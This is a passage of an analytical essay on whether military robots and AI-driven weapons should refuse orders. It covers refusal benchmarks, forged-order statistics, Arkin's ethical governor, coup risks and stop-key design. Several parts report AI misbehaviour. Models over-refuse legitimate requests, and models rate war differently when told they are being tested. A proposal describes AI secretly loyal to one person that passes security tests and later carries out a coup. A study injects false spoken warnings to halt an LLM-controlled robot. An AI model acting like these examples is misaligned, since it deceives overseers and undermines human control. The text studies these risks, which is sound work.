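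Models are much better at rejecting openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help with clear violations, such as attacking civilians or using banned weapons. Most models refused more than 90 per cent, and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent. Yet GPT-4o chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulated conflicts. The likely reason is that the violations were explicit in the 322 requests, while in the simulation the model only had to choose its next move.

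The same model family can make both kinds of mistake. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 refused 57 and 60 per cent of the veterans' legitimate questions, and Gemini 2.5 attacked civilian targets in one in six of its simulated conflicts. Models often refuse requests because of how they sound, but whether an attack is lawful depends on who is at the target and what the attack would do to them. A model might therefore refuse a lawful request for help building an explosive charge to breach a door, yet obey an order to "proceed to the next target on the list" when that target is a hospital.

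Training a model to refuse less would help the soldier with the first request, but it would not make the model better at checking the second. The model may also become less likely to object even when it does notice the hospital.

### Do newer models do better?

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave somewhat newer models a harder test. In January and February 2026, it evaluated nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action, and judges checked the recommendation against lists of legal requirements written by experts in military law.

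| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| **GPT-5.4 Pro** | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 2.9% | 79.0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| **Phi-3 Mini** | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 1.5% | 31.0% |

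In Li, Wang and colleagues' figures for nine models, those that refused more also tended to comply more with the law. The correlation was about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match, so their conclusion that refusal and legal compliance are "completely decoupled" is too strong. Most of that correlation comes from the three small models, which rarely refused or complied. Among models of similar size the link disappears, so a refusal rate would not help an army choose between them. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but respected fewer constraints, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate and the lowest compliance of the three large open models.

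The refusals were also inconsistent. The three leading commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the researchers describe the violence as similar. If the refusals were based on the law, there would be no reason for this difference.

The small models' results matter most for robots, because a robot that must keep working when its radio fails needs a model on board, and its hardware may have room only for a small one. The small models often approved attacks on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have special protection. Compressing the models to save memory made this much worse. Llama 3.2 3B respected 31.0 per cent of constraints at the usual precision and 7.5 per cent in its most compressed form. The judges were language models, including three of the models under test, so small differences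 near the top of the table may not mean much, but the gap between 92 and 31 per cent is too large for the choice of judges to explain.

Another problem with every test of this kind is that models may answer more cautiously when a prompt reveals that it is a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence announcing a test of alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for every model.

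The sentence also changed which factor affected the ratings most. Without it, the chance of winning had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to winning, as not all of them gave more weight to civilians.

Starting a war is a different decision from carrying out a lieutenant's order, and few real evaluators tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested. But a model that recognizes a test from subtler clues might also behave better in the test than in the field. Testers can check for this by comparing how the model behaves in scenarios that look like tests and in ones that look like ordinary operations.

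The newer results show real progress but don't overturn the older ones. The leading models now follow the law more often than not in complicated scenarios, but even the best missed 8 per cent of the legal constraints.

### Why most suspicions would be wrong

Even if a developer trained a model to be far better than any of these at spotting forged orders, most of the model's refusals could still hit genuine ones. The earlier example assumed 10 bad orders in every 10,000, with 99 per cent of them caught and 1 per cent of the rest wrongly refused. If all the bad orders are forgeries, the expected results are:

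| | Refused | Obeyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forged** | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| **Genuine** | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| **Total** | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

About 91 per cent of the refusals (99.9 out of 109.8) hit genuine orders, because there are 999 genuine orders for every forgery.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. Let *q* be the share of orders that are forged, *d* the share of forgeries that the model catches and *f* the share of genuine orders that it wrongly refuses. The chance that a refused order really is forged is:

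*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

With *q* = 0.001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, this comes to 9 per cent. That is ninety times the 0.1 per cent chance of forgery before the model flagged the order, but the order is still probably genuine.

The thresholds worked out earlier assume that the worse mistake is nine times as bad as the other. By those thresholds, 9 per cent is just below the 10 per cent needed to refuse an order to fire and far below the 90 per cent needed to refuse an order to cease fire.

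Catching more forgeries would barely help, because even if the model caught every one, 91 per cent of its refusals would still be wrong. For even half of its refusals to be right, the developer would have to cut the share of legitimate orders it refuses from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The models in the cyber-defence study refused 12.2 per cent of legitimate requests, and at that rate only about one refusal in 120 would be of a forged order.

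The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how often the enemy forges orders, which the robot cannot know. If an enemy had captured a radio and was sending one in ten of the orders the robot received, about 92 per cent of the same model's refusals would be correct. The enemy can change both how many orders it forges and how it words them. An enemy with a copy of the model could test wordings in private and send only those the model accepts, and the 99 per cent detection rate would then fall sharply.

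If models react to how an order sounds, the wrongful refusals will cluster on orders to use force. Suppose that 1,000 of the genuine orders are orders to use force, and that these account for all 100 or so wrongful refusals. The robot would then refuse about one in ten lawful orders to use force, although its overall error rate was still 1 per cent.

A model's suspicion still has some value, but it is a better reason to ask for confirmation than to refuse. Confirming about 110 orders out of 10,000 is a modest burden if the communications link works and someone has time to answer. The robot could reserve outright refusal for stronger evidence, such as a failed signature check or a red cross that several sensors detect. The burden would be heaviest during combat, when orders to use force are most common and officers have the least time to confirm them.

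## Should a robot be able to refuse its own commander?

Suppose engineers solved these problems and built a robot that could reliably recognize an unlawful order. Its commander then sends it a validly signed order to fire on soldiers who have surrendered. People would still disagree about whether the robot should refuse, because they disagree about who should have the final say. Some want the robot to behave as a conscientious soldier would. Others think its refusal would weaken human responsibility, or would give part of the commander's authority to whoever wrote the robot's rules.

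### Arkin's weapon that withholds fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for refusal, starting from how badly people behave in war. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and well over a third said the military should allow torture in some circumstances. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behavior.

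The causes of this behavior need not apply to a robot. It does not have to shoot first to save itself when it is unsure of a target, and it feels no anger over a dead friend. Arkin expects such robots to behave imperfectly but better than soldiers. The survey shows that soldiers often fail, but not that robots would do better.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Their design relies on an *ethical governor*, a gate between the robot's planner and its weapons. It holds two lists of rules that people write in advance. Prohibitions (*F*) come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations (*O*) come from the rules of engagement for the mission. The governor gives permission to fire, *P*, only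 if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does:

*P* = ¬(*F*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *F*<sub>*m*</sub>) ∧ (*O*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *O*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The robot therefore fires only when the law allows the shot and the mission requires it.

Arkin's group tried this on a simulated drone that found enemy troops gathered in a cemetery, a scenario based on a 2006 report about the Taliban. The mission required the drone to attack enemy troops, but the governor blocked the strike because attacks near cultural property were prohibited. This rule was cruder than the law, under which a protected site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. An enemy who knew the rule could set up mortars among the graves. Arkin's group also assumed that the drone had identified the troops correctly.

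Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, doubts that machines can follow the law as easily as they would have to for Arkin's argument to work. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, notes that legal rules range from very specific to very abstract, and many depend on words with no fixed meaning. One provision of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can require a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how strictly one reads "reasonable." Soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, which most machines could not do when Schieman wrote. Language models now handle words like "reasonable" far better than Arkin's hand-written logic could, though even the best ones still miss some legal constraints.

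### The human override

Arkin and his co-authors would reluctantly let people overrule the governor. Two authorized people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a coded message to make the weapon fire against a prohibition. The screen first lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator has to check them off one by one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

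The justification for the override is that a commander might have to break the law of war to prevent an "imminent catastrophe", a phrase from the philosopher Michael Walzer. But Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out. Without it, the weapon could err only by failing to fire. An operator can stop the weapon without a second key or an explanation.

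The second key offers little protection when the superior who holds it ordered the crime. Lieutenant Calley said that his captain had ordered the killings at My Lai. The captain denied it and a court-martial acquitted him, but if Calley's account was true, requiring the captain's key would not have prevented the massacre.

The logic of the override also has a flaw. It combines the governor's permission with the operator's override through an "exclusive or", which means that an active override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator activates the override to stop it. A second later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, the reversal now allows the weapon to fire. The two-key rule would prevent this only if the system demanded the keys again at that moment. It would be safer to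 give stopping its own switch:

Fire = ¬Stop ∧ (*P* ∨ Two keys)

Under this rule, nothing that the governor or the key-holders do can cancel a stop command.

### Could the law require machines that refuse?

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, go further than Arkin and argue that commanders will eventually have a legal duty to use machines that can refuse orders. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Grimal and Pollard argue convincingly that if a commander has a machine that reliably detects unlawful attacks, leaving it switched off neglects a feasible precaution.

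They also conclude that commanders will have to "respect" the machine's decision not to follow an order, but this follows less easily. Commanders can have a duty to consult the best available instrument without having a duty to do what it recommends. For example, a commander might have a recent photograph that the machine lacks. The duty of precaution would then require the commander to weigh the photograph against the machine's assessment, and it could favor either.

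Their proposed test puts an order through several stages:

1. The machine authenticates the order.
2. It checks whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It keeps repeating these checks.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement, and looks for improper motives such as revenge.
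4. It either lets the order proceed or refuses it.

The robot can refuse in three ways. In *passive refusal*, it tells the commander what it has noticed and lets the commander give a similar order again. In *active refusal*, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones. In *preventative refusal*, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

One of their four scenarios involves a fighter pilot in a dogfight. The radar identifies an enemy aircraft and the pilot decides to fire. The pilot logged in at the start of the shift, so the order counts as authentic, and the system confirms that the target is military. It then checks for civilian harm and finds that falling debris could hit people on the ground, a risk the pilot has missed because of bad weather or a navigational error. The system refuses passively or actively, and the pilot can still give a similar order.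 If the system had found no problem, it would probably have skipped the third stage because there was so little time.

Grimal and Pollard accept that this may slightly increase the risk to the pilot. "Slightly" seems optimistic, because the enemy pilot may fire during the pause. The scenario is a better argument for a warning. A pilot who did not know about the people below would probably want to know, and could then make an informed decision.

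The proposed motive check is harder to defend. It would have the machine reject some orders that comply with the law of war if it detects human error, such as a commander acting out of revenge. But a furious commander can still choose a lawful target. Refusing that order wouldn't protect anyone the law protects, and the machine would have to infer the commander's state of mind from very little evidence.

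They compare the whole system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's mistakes without fuss. The comparison also supports their critics because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet in 2019.

In Grimal and Pollard's last scenario, a submarine commander receives a nuclear launch order and then loses all communications. Although they are among the most committed advocates of robot refusal, they choose passive rather than preventative refusal here. The machine would caution the commander, who would then decide. They doubt that states would give a machine more power than that over nuclear weapons, and they want strategic decisions to stay with humans.

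### Preventing a crime without obeying the law

If the robot refuses to shoot the surrendered soldiers, they live, but their commander has not obeyed the law, having tried and failed to break it. Holland Michel argues that complying with the law means being able to break it and choosing not to, so a machine that makes the breach impossible removes the choice. The result is "some third thing", neither compliance nor a violation. The more closely a machine's refusals match the law, the less its user can choose to comply.

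A human gunner who refused the same order would also prevent the crime without making the commander law-abiding, and nobody thinks she should fire to preserve the commander's freedom of choice. But the gunner herself has obeyed the law, and when a robot refuses, it is not obvious that anyone on the scene has. The people who designed the robot to refuse arguably complied on everyone's behalf, but they may have done so years earlier, without knowing about this attack.

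This argument matters little to the soldiers whose lives the robot spares. It has more force as a prediction about commanders, who may stop checking their own orders if they expect a robot to catch the bad ones. Suppose 100 planned attacks would be unlawful. A careful commander catches 90 of them, and the robot catches nine of the remaining ten, so one goes ahead. If the commander stops checking and the robot catches 90 of the 100, ten go ahead, the same number as with a careful commander and no robot.

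An override or a warning partly answers Holland Michel's objection. A commander who sees that a target is unlawful and decides not to attack it, despite being able to insist, has complied with the law in the ordinary sense. But if commanders can still insist, some will order unlawful attacks.

### The freedom to hold back

Even a robot that never broke the law might kill people whom a soldier would have spared. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than people do, but still objects to them because the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets without requiring them to. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may lawfully shoot him or let him sleep. A weapon that attacks everything it lawfully can would remove that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as essential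 to human dignity, and use it to justify a legal requirement for meaningful human control.

Arkin's governor lets a robot refuse an illegal order but not spare a target out of mercy. It requires an obligation before the weapon may fire, which prevents many unnecessary attacks. But once an obligation applies and no prohibition does, the weapon has to fire unless a person intervenes.

Arkin cites Second World War interviews with 400 American soldiers that are relevant here, although he uses them for another purpose. Only 15 per cent of the soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how the interviewer arrived at these figures. If they are roughly right, they show a failure of military training, but they may also show that many soldiers chose not to kill.

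Soldiers have limited freedom to hold their fire. The law of war does not require a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy, but military law may require it once an officer gives the order. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore most persuasive for the many moments when a soldier has general permission to fire but no specific order to do so. People could also exercise restraint earlier by writing stricter rules of engagement, as General McChrystal did in Afghanistan. Such rules would spare whole categories of people, but not the individual a soldier decides to spare after seeing his face.

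Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics who make arguments of this kind compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research show that real people under fire do much worse. Compassion may save some lives, but Heller argues that anger and stress take far more, and that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad outcomes.

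This reply is strong against anyone who claims that soldiers generally follow the law better than machines could, but weaker against Shany and Shereshevsky, who already grant that machines might follow it better. Heller also argues that compassion is irrelevant to compliance with the law of war. They could accept this, because they are concerned with what people do beyond what the law requires. The remaining disagreement is partly about numbers. Most people would accept replacing soldiers with machines if it prevented a hundred massacres and ended a few acts of mercy, but nobody has the data to say what the real numbers would be.

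Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon only applies targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so the people who chose those rules decide to kill. By the same reasoning, if a robot holds its fire because of a rule, the person who wrote the rule has overruled the commander.

### Soldiers as a check on coups

Another argument for refusal is that it could protect people from their own government. Anyone who wants to seize power or crush protests by force needs thousands of others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

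Robots that always obeyed would remove this obstacle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would no longer need human support. They also argue that the head of an AI project could build military robots that pass every security test but are secretly loyal to that person. Those robots could carry out a coup once the armed forces had deployed them.

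Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in an interview. According to the summary *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, he said that soldiers follow orders but would refuse truly unconscionable ones, and he contrasted them with an army of 10 million drones controlled by a few people.

Amodei accepts some uses of autonomous weapons, writing in an essay quoted by Nonzero that they "have legitimate uses in defending democracy". In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he objected that current leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Engineers might overcome that objection by building more reliable systems, but this would make the worry about an army without soldiers more serious, because drones that do exactly what they are told would also help a would-be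 dictator.

Human refusal is not a dependable check either. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities court-martialed him, and the army went in anyway.

Soldiers make many separate decisions about whether to obey. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 units, and each unit's commander has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If 20 robot units instead run identical software with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, they will all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey is 90 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so 12 per cent is too low, but the gap would remain large unless they nearly always made the same choice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent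 providers, which would restore some of this independence.

### Robots that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. They want to prevent "AI henchmen", systems that serve their principals whether or not the orders are legal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains that the proposed systems would pursue a principal's interests only within the law. The law would place duties directly on the AI without giving it the rights of a person.

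*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that developers cannot simply write such obedience into a modern AI system, because they train it on data and its behavior does not reduce to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that an action that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when machines do it at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to an AI.

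Coups are an especially hard case, because the individual orders may look ordinary. An order to surround the parliament and let nobody in could be part of a coup or protect the members from one. The law of war offers little help, since nobody is attacking an enemy. The robot would have to determine who lawfully holds office, whether a declared state of emergency is valid and perhaps what the constitution means, while rival officials and their lawyers gave it opposite answers.

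A robot's ability to refuse a usurper also gives a foreign enemy a new way to deceive it. The enemy could forge evidence that the president had lost office, rather than forge a presidential order. If the robot believed the evidence, it would reject genuine orders in the middle of a war while correctly following its rules.

### Power for whoever writes the rules

A robot's built-in ability to refuse orders depends on people as well as the law, because somebody has to turn the law into something a machine can apply. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the people who write the rules of engagement for lethal robots, and those who translate them into machine-readable form, would bear great responsibility. They would also have great power. An engineer who defined "threat" too narrowly could block thousands of lawful orders, and a minister who controlled the definitions could remove an inconvenient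 one.

One of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios shows how this could happen through official channels. A headquarters orders a robot to obtain information "by any means necessary". The robot should ask what that means and, if it gets no answer, assume that the order covers only lawful means and refuse to torture anyone. But a government may have changed its definition of torture, as the George W. Bush administration tried to do. Grimal and Pollard reply that treaties should outrank military manuals, so a manual may explain a treaty but not weaken it. That ranking is right, but a government that controlled the software could load its own interpretation of the treaty.

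The coup argument therefore supports refusal only if plotters cannot easily rewrite the refusal rules. If one official can change the rules for every robot, a plotter needs only that official's help or password, instead of the support of 20 unit commanders. Requiring several institutions to approve changes would make tampering harder, but it would also slow legitimate corrections. Rules that nobody could change would be worse still, since even a well-meaning author will make mistakes that need correcting.

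### Between obeying and refusing

A robot that doubts an order has other options besides carrying it out or rejecting it:

| Response | What the robot does | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | Waits for the commander to clarify the order | Ambiguous orders | Needs time and a working link |
| **Warn** | Shows the commander its evidence, then obeys if the commander confirms | A mistaken or deceived commander | People stop reading frequent false warnings |
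| **Delay** | Holds the action for a fixed time, then obeys unless someone cancels | Targets that will not move | Useless against a sudden threat |
| **Require a second approver** | Obeys only if another authorized person agrees | A commander who is angry or corrupt | Fails if both people share the plan or the false information |
| **Report** | Obeys, then sends a record to someone outside the unit | Deterring abuse | Too late for the victims |

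Which response works depends mainly on why the order is bad. The deceived commander in the convoy case does not want to kill families, so a picture from the robot's camera may be enough to stop the attack without the robot having to defy anyone. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes probably made a mistake of this kind in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner they took for an attacker. Arkin cites research suggesting that they fitted new information to what they already believed, and Grimal and Pollard suggest that a machine check might have picked up the aircraft's civilian identification signal. A prominent warning might have been enough to stop the crew from firing.

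Warnings do little when the commander already knows the facts, as when an officer knowingly orders a robot to shoot soldiers who have their hands up. In that case the robot needs to get another person's approval or refuse. If the order is to attack protesters, that person should come from outside the chain of command, perhaps from a court or the legislature, because the commander's immediate superior may be part of the plot.

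In the earlier comparison, the expected harm was *pA* for obeying a doubtful order and (1 − *p*)*B* for refusing it. Asking the commander has an expected harm of *C*, which comes from waiting for an answer. If the commander will answer correctly, asking is the best choice when *C* is smaller than both *pA* and (1 − *p*)*B*.

In the earlier example, an order to fire that a model had flagged as a possible forgery had a 9 per cent chance of being forged, and wrongly firing was nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire. If *B* is 1, the expected harm is 0.81 from obeying and 0.91 from refusing. Asking for confirmation is better than either as long as waiting does less than 0.81 units of harm. Waiting may do almost no harm if the target is a parked ammunition truck, but if it is an incoming missile, waiting is as bad as refusing, so asking has no advantage.

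Reporting interferes least with command, and it could help with soldiers' failure to report their comrades, which the Iraq survey exposed, since a robot has no such loyalty. It would also provide evidence for a trial. But soldiers may resent equipment that reports them and find ways to disable it, and a radio report could reveal the unit's position. To avoid this, the robot could store the record and send it later, provided nobody in the unit can erase it.

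Outright refusal is easiest to justify when a warning would be pointless and a mistaken refusal would do little harm. An order to attack prisoners who have surrendered is a good example. If the robot is wrong about the surrender, its commander can usually send someone to check, and the attack can wait. Refusing to fire on incoming missiles is much harder to justify, because there is little time to check and a mistake could be deadly. If the order is to cease fire, the robot should obey immediately and raise any doubts afterwards.

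## Who should be able to stop a robot?

Many people besides a robot's commander may need to stop it. Letting anyone stop it would also let the enemy do so, but if stopping it requires a cryptographic key, a friendly soldier who has wandered into the line of fire cannot stop it, and neither can a commander whose radio was destroyed along with the vehicle.

An industrial robot normally has an emergency-stop button that anyone can press, because the people near it work there and a needless stop does little harm. Older autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, also have someone from their own side nearby. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, the user sits near the weapon, sees what is changing around it and can deactivate it.

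That arrangement fails when robots go forward alone. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack in which most of the people close enough to press a button would have been Russian. Strangers can also reach robots away from an attack. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that two local cyclists pulled the robot out with a rope. A saboteur could have got just as close. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October, so such encounters may not be rare.

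### False warnings to a household robot

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) measured how easily a stranger can stop a robot whose planner takes in speech from its surroundings. They used four models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the research group OpenGVLab, as the planner of a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping.

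The researchers put short, false safety warnings into the transcript. This is not a jailbreak, because a safe robot ought to stop when someone warns it of danger. They tried seven versions of the model's standing instructions, one with no defense and six that told it how to treat what it heard:

| Instruction to the model | Average stop rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| **No defense** | 67.6% | 45.0–84.0% |
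| **Heed only registered voices** | 57.8% | 39.0–94.0% |
| **Check the warning against the camera** | 30.6% | 10.4–71.0% |
| **Slow down and ask the operator** | 24.2% | 7.9–45.0% |
| **Reason through a checklist first** | 22.0% | 12.0–34.0% |
| **Ignore the microphone** | 11.7% | 1.7–30.0% |
| **Wait for several consistent warnings** | 9.1% | 0.0–30.0% |

These figures cover only the five most effective of 15 warnings. Across all 15, the undefended models stopped between 9.6 and 40.4 per cent of the time. When there was no false warning, they stopped needlessly in fewer than 0.5 per cent of trials.

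Telling the models to ignore the microphone also made them ignore real danger. The share of genuine hazards they responded to fell below 7 per cent for all four models. GPT-5-Nano resisted the false warnings best under this instruction, stopping in 1.7 per cent of trials, but it responded to only 0.6 per cent of genuine hazards. Waiting for several warnings has a similar drawback, since a person about to be crushed may shout only once.

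A tester who counted only full stops would have mistaken some failures for successes. When told to ignore the microphone, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10 per cent of trials, but in another 88 per cent it used its turn to acknowledge the warning and explain that it would not act on it. It often stalled even without a warning, but false warnings still raised the share of disrupted trials by 31.5 percentage points.

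Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed. False warnings stopped it in 14.5 per cent of trials, against 13.8 per cent for the ordinary version. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that the models some armed forces want, with fewer refusals, like the one EdgeRunner AI altered, may be no harder for an enemy to halt.

### What a transcript leaves out

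Speech-to-text software discards the voice, so an operator, a child and a hidden loudspeaker can all produce the same line of text. A model told to obey only registered voices has no voice to compare with the register, which probably explains why that instruction helped so little. It made matters worse with two of the models. For example, it raised Qwen3-VL's stop rate from 84 to 94 per cent. A label such as "verified speaker" is useful only if another component checked the sound before the software transcribed it.

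The planner also had no readings from the robot's motors or battery, so it could not check a spoken warning against the robot's condition. A more capable model might judge better which warnings are plausible, but it still could not tell from a transcript what the speaker's voice sounded like.

Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the model, such as voice recognition before transcription, hardware that takes its own measurements and stops the robot based on them, or a separate program that classifies warnings. They did not test any of these, and a good imitation of a commander's voice might defeat the voice recognition.

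Their results do offer some support for keeping orders away from background noise. When the operator's instructions came as text and only other people's speech came through the microphone, false warnings stopped the models in 2.2 to 3.9 per cent of trials. When the instructions also arrived as speech, the range was 4.9 to 14.0 per cent. (Both ranges average over all the warnings and instructions.)

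A military robot can separate commands from other speech more strictly than a household robot can. The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest calls for spoken orders, but a commander can speak into a headset and send the result as a signed order, so the robot never has to take commands through its own microphone. It still needs the microphone to hear its surroundings, including someone shouting that there are children in the cellar.

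### Stop buttons and stop keys

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises designing robots to carry out valid commands only from their "control entity", the person or software that a commander has authorized to control them. The operator should be able to abort the mission where feasible, but outsiders should not. The guide also recommends separating the abort function from the AI software, so that it works even if the AI's planner malfunctions or resists shutdown.

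The guide suggests that several operators on a training range may need the power to cease fire, which is sensible because almost everyone there is friendly. By the threshold worked out earlier, a robot should obey an order to cease fire unless the chance that it is forged is above nine in ten. The chance is far lower than that for a shout of "stop" in a supply depot, but it could easily be higher for 28 robots attacking a trench with no soldiers of their own nearby. A robot could therefore accept anyone's stop command in the depot and require a key at the front. This rule works badly in a village where both sides are fighting from house to house.

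A useful compromise would be to give every soldier a *stop-only key*, a small radio tag that can halt a nearby robot's weapons but never start them. The tag would protect a soldier in the line of fire and let a captain from a neighboring unit intervene without gaining any other authority over the robot. An enemy who stole one could not use it to make the robot fire on its owners.

More tags also mean more chances to lose one. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing a tag to the enemy on a given day, independently of the others. With three holders, the chance that the enemy gets at least one tag is 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 6 per cent. With 30 holders, it is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45 per cent. The army could change the codes daily and limit each tag to a short range, so that a stolen tag could stop only one robot, but an attacker may only need to silence one machine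 gun for a minute.

The stop control also has to be hard to trigger by accident. The guide gives the example of a switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order. A trained operator can do that quickly, but a frightened soldier who has never used the robot may not be able to.

Under the guide, a robot that receives an invalid command should refuse it, alert the operator and follow a predefined response, which might be a fail-safe action or no action. If the fail-safe action is to halt, an enemy could stop the robot by sending it commands with bad signatures. It is usually safer for the robot to report the bad command and continue with its last valid order.

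### When the link goes silent

An enemy can jam a stop command, however well the army protects it against forgery. Designers can get around this by making the robot continue only while it keeps receiving an authenticated signal. Jamming cannot block a stop of this kind, but it can cause one. How much the enemy gains depends on what the robot does next:

| Response to silence | Where it works best | What the enemy gains by jamming |
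|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | A ground robot with room to stand still | A stationary target, or a blocked road |
| **Return** | An aircraft or supply robot with a safe way back | An abandoned mission, and perhaps a trail to the operators |
| **Loiter** | A drone whose link often fades briefly | Wasted fuel and a predictable flight path |
| **Disable itself** | A robot that the enemy is about to capture | A lost robot for the price of a jammer |
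| **Carry on** | A short attack within tight limits | An attack that nobody can call off |

Returning can save the robot, but it depends on navigation that the enemy may also have corrupted. Iran says it captured an RQ-170 this way, though its account is disputed. A returning robot may also be carrying live weapons in an uncertain state, so the guide advises designers to let crews make the weapons safe when they recover it.

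A robot can disable itself by erasing its cryptographic keys, blowing itself up, or something in between. Erasing keys does little harm if the army can reload them. An explosion is permanent and may hurt people nearby, so briefly losing contact is a poor reason to set one off. Evidence of capture, such as someone opening the casing, is a better trigger.

The US Department of Defense advises that a robot should enter a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time, and that operators should be able to choose new recovery points during a mission. Its examples include poorly designed responses. One drone had no return point in its software and would have kept flying until it was out of range. An uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state, which was to spin until it ran out of fuel.

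When communications fail, a robot's weapon and its movement do not need the same response. The guide recommends that a weapon with communication problems not select new targets, and that approvals for existing targets expire. This resembles the rule that the Pentagon dropped from its directive in 2023, although the guide is only advisory. A designer could set a short timer for the weapon and a longer one for movement, so that thirty seconds of jamming would stop the gun from firing without sending the robot home. A commander who expects heavy jamming will want a longer weapon timer, but that also extends the time in which the robot can fire and nobody can stop it.

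Reconnection is risky as well. The guide describes an aircraft that loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. If the link comes back, the aircraft and its weapons should be in the state the operator expects. The order to fire should not take effect ten minutes late, when friendly troops may have reached the target.

### People a robot must heed but not obey

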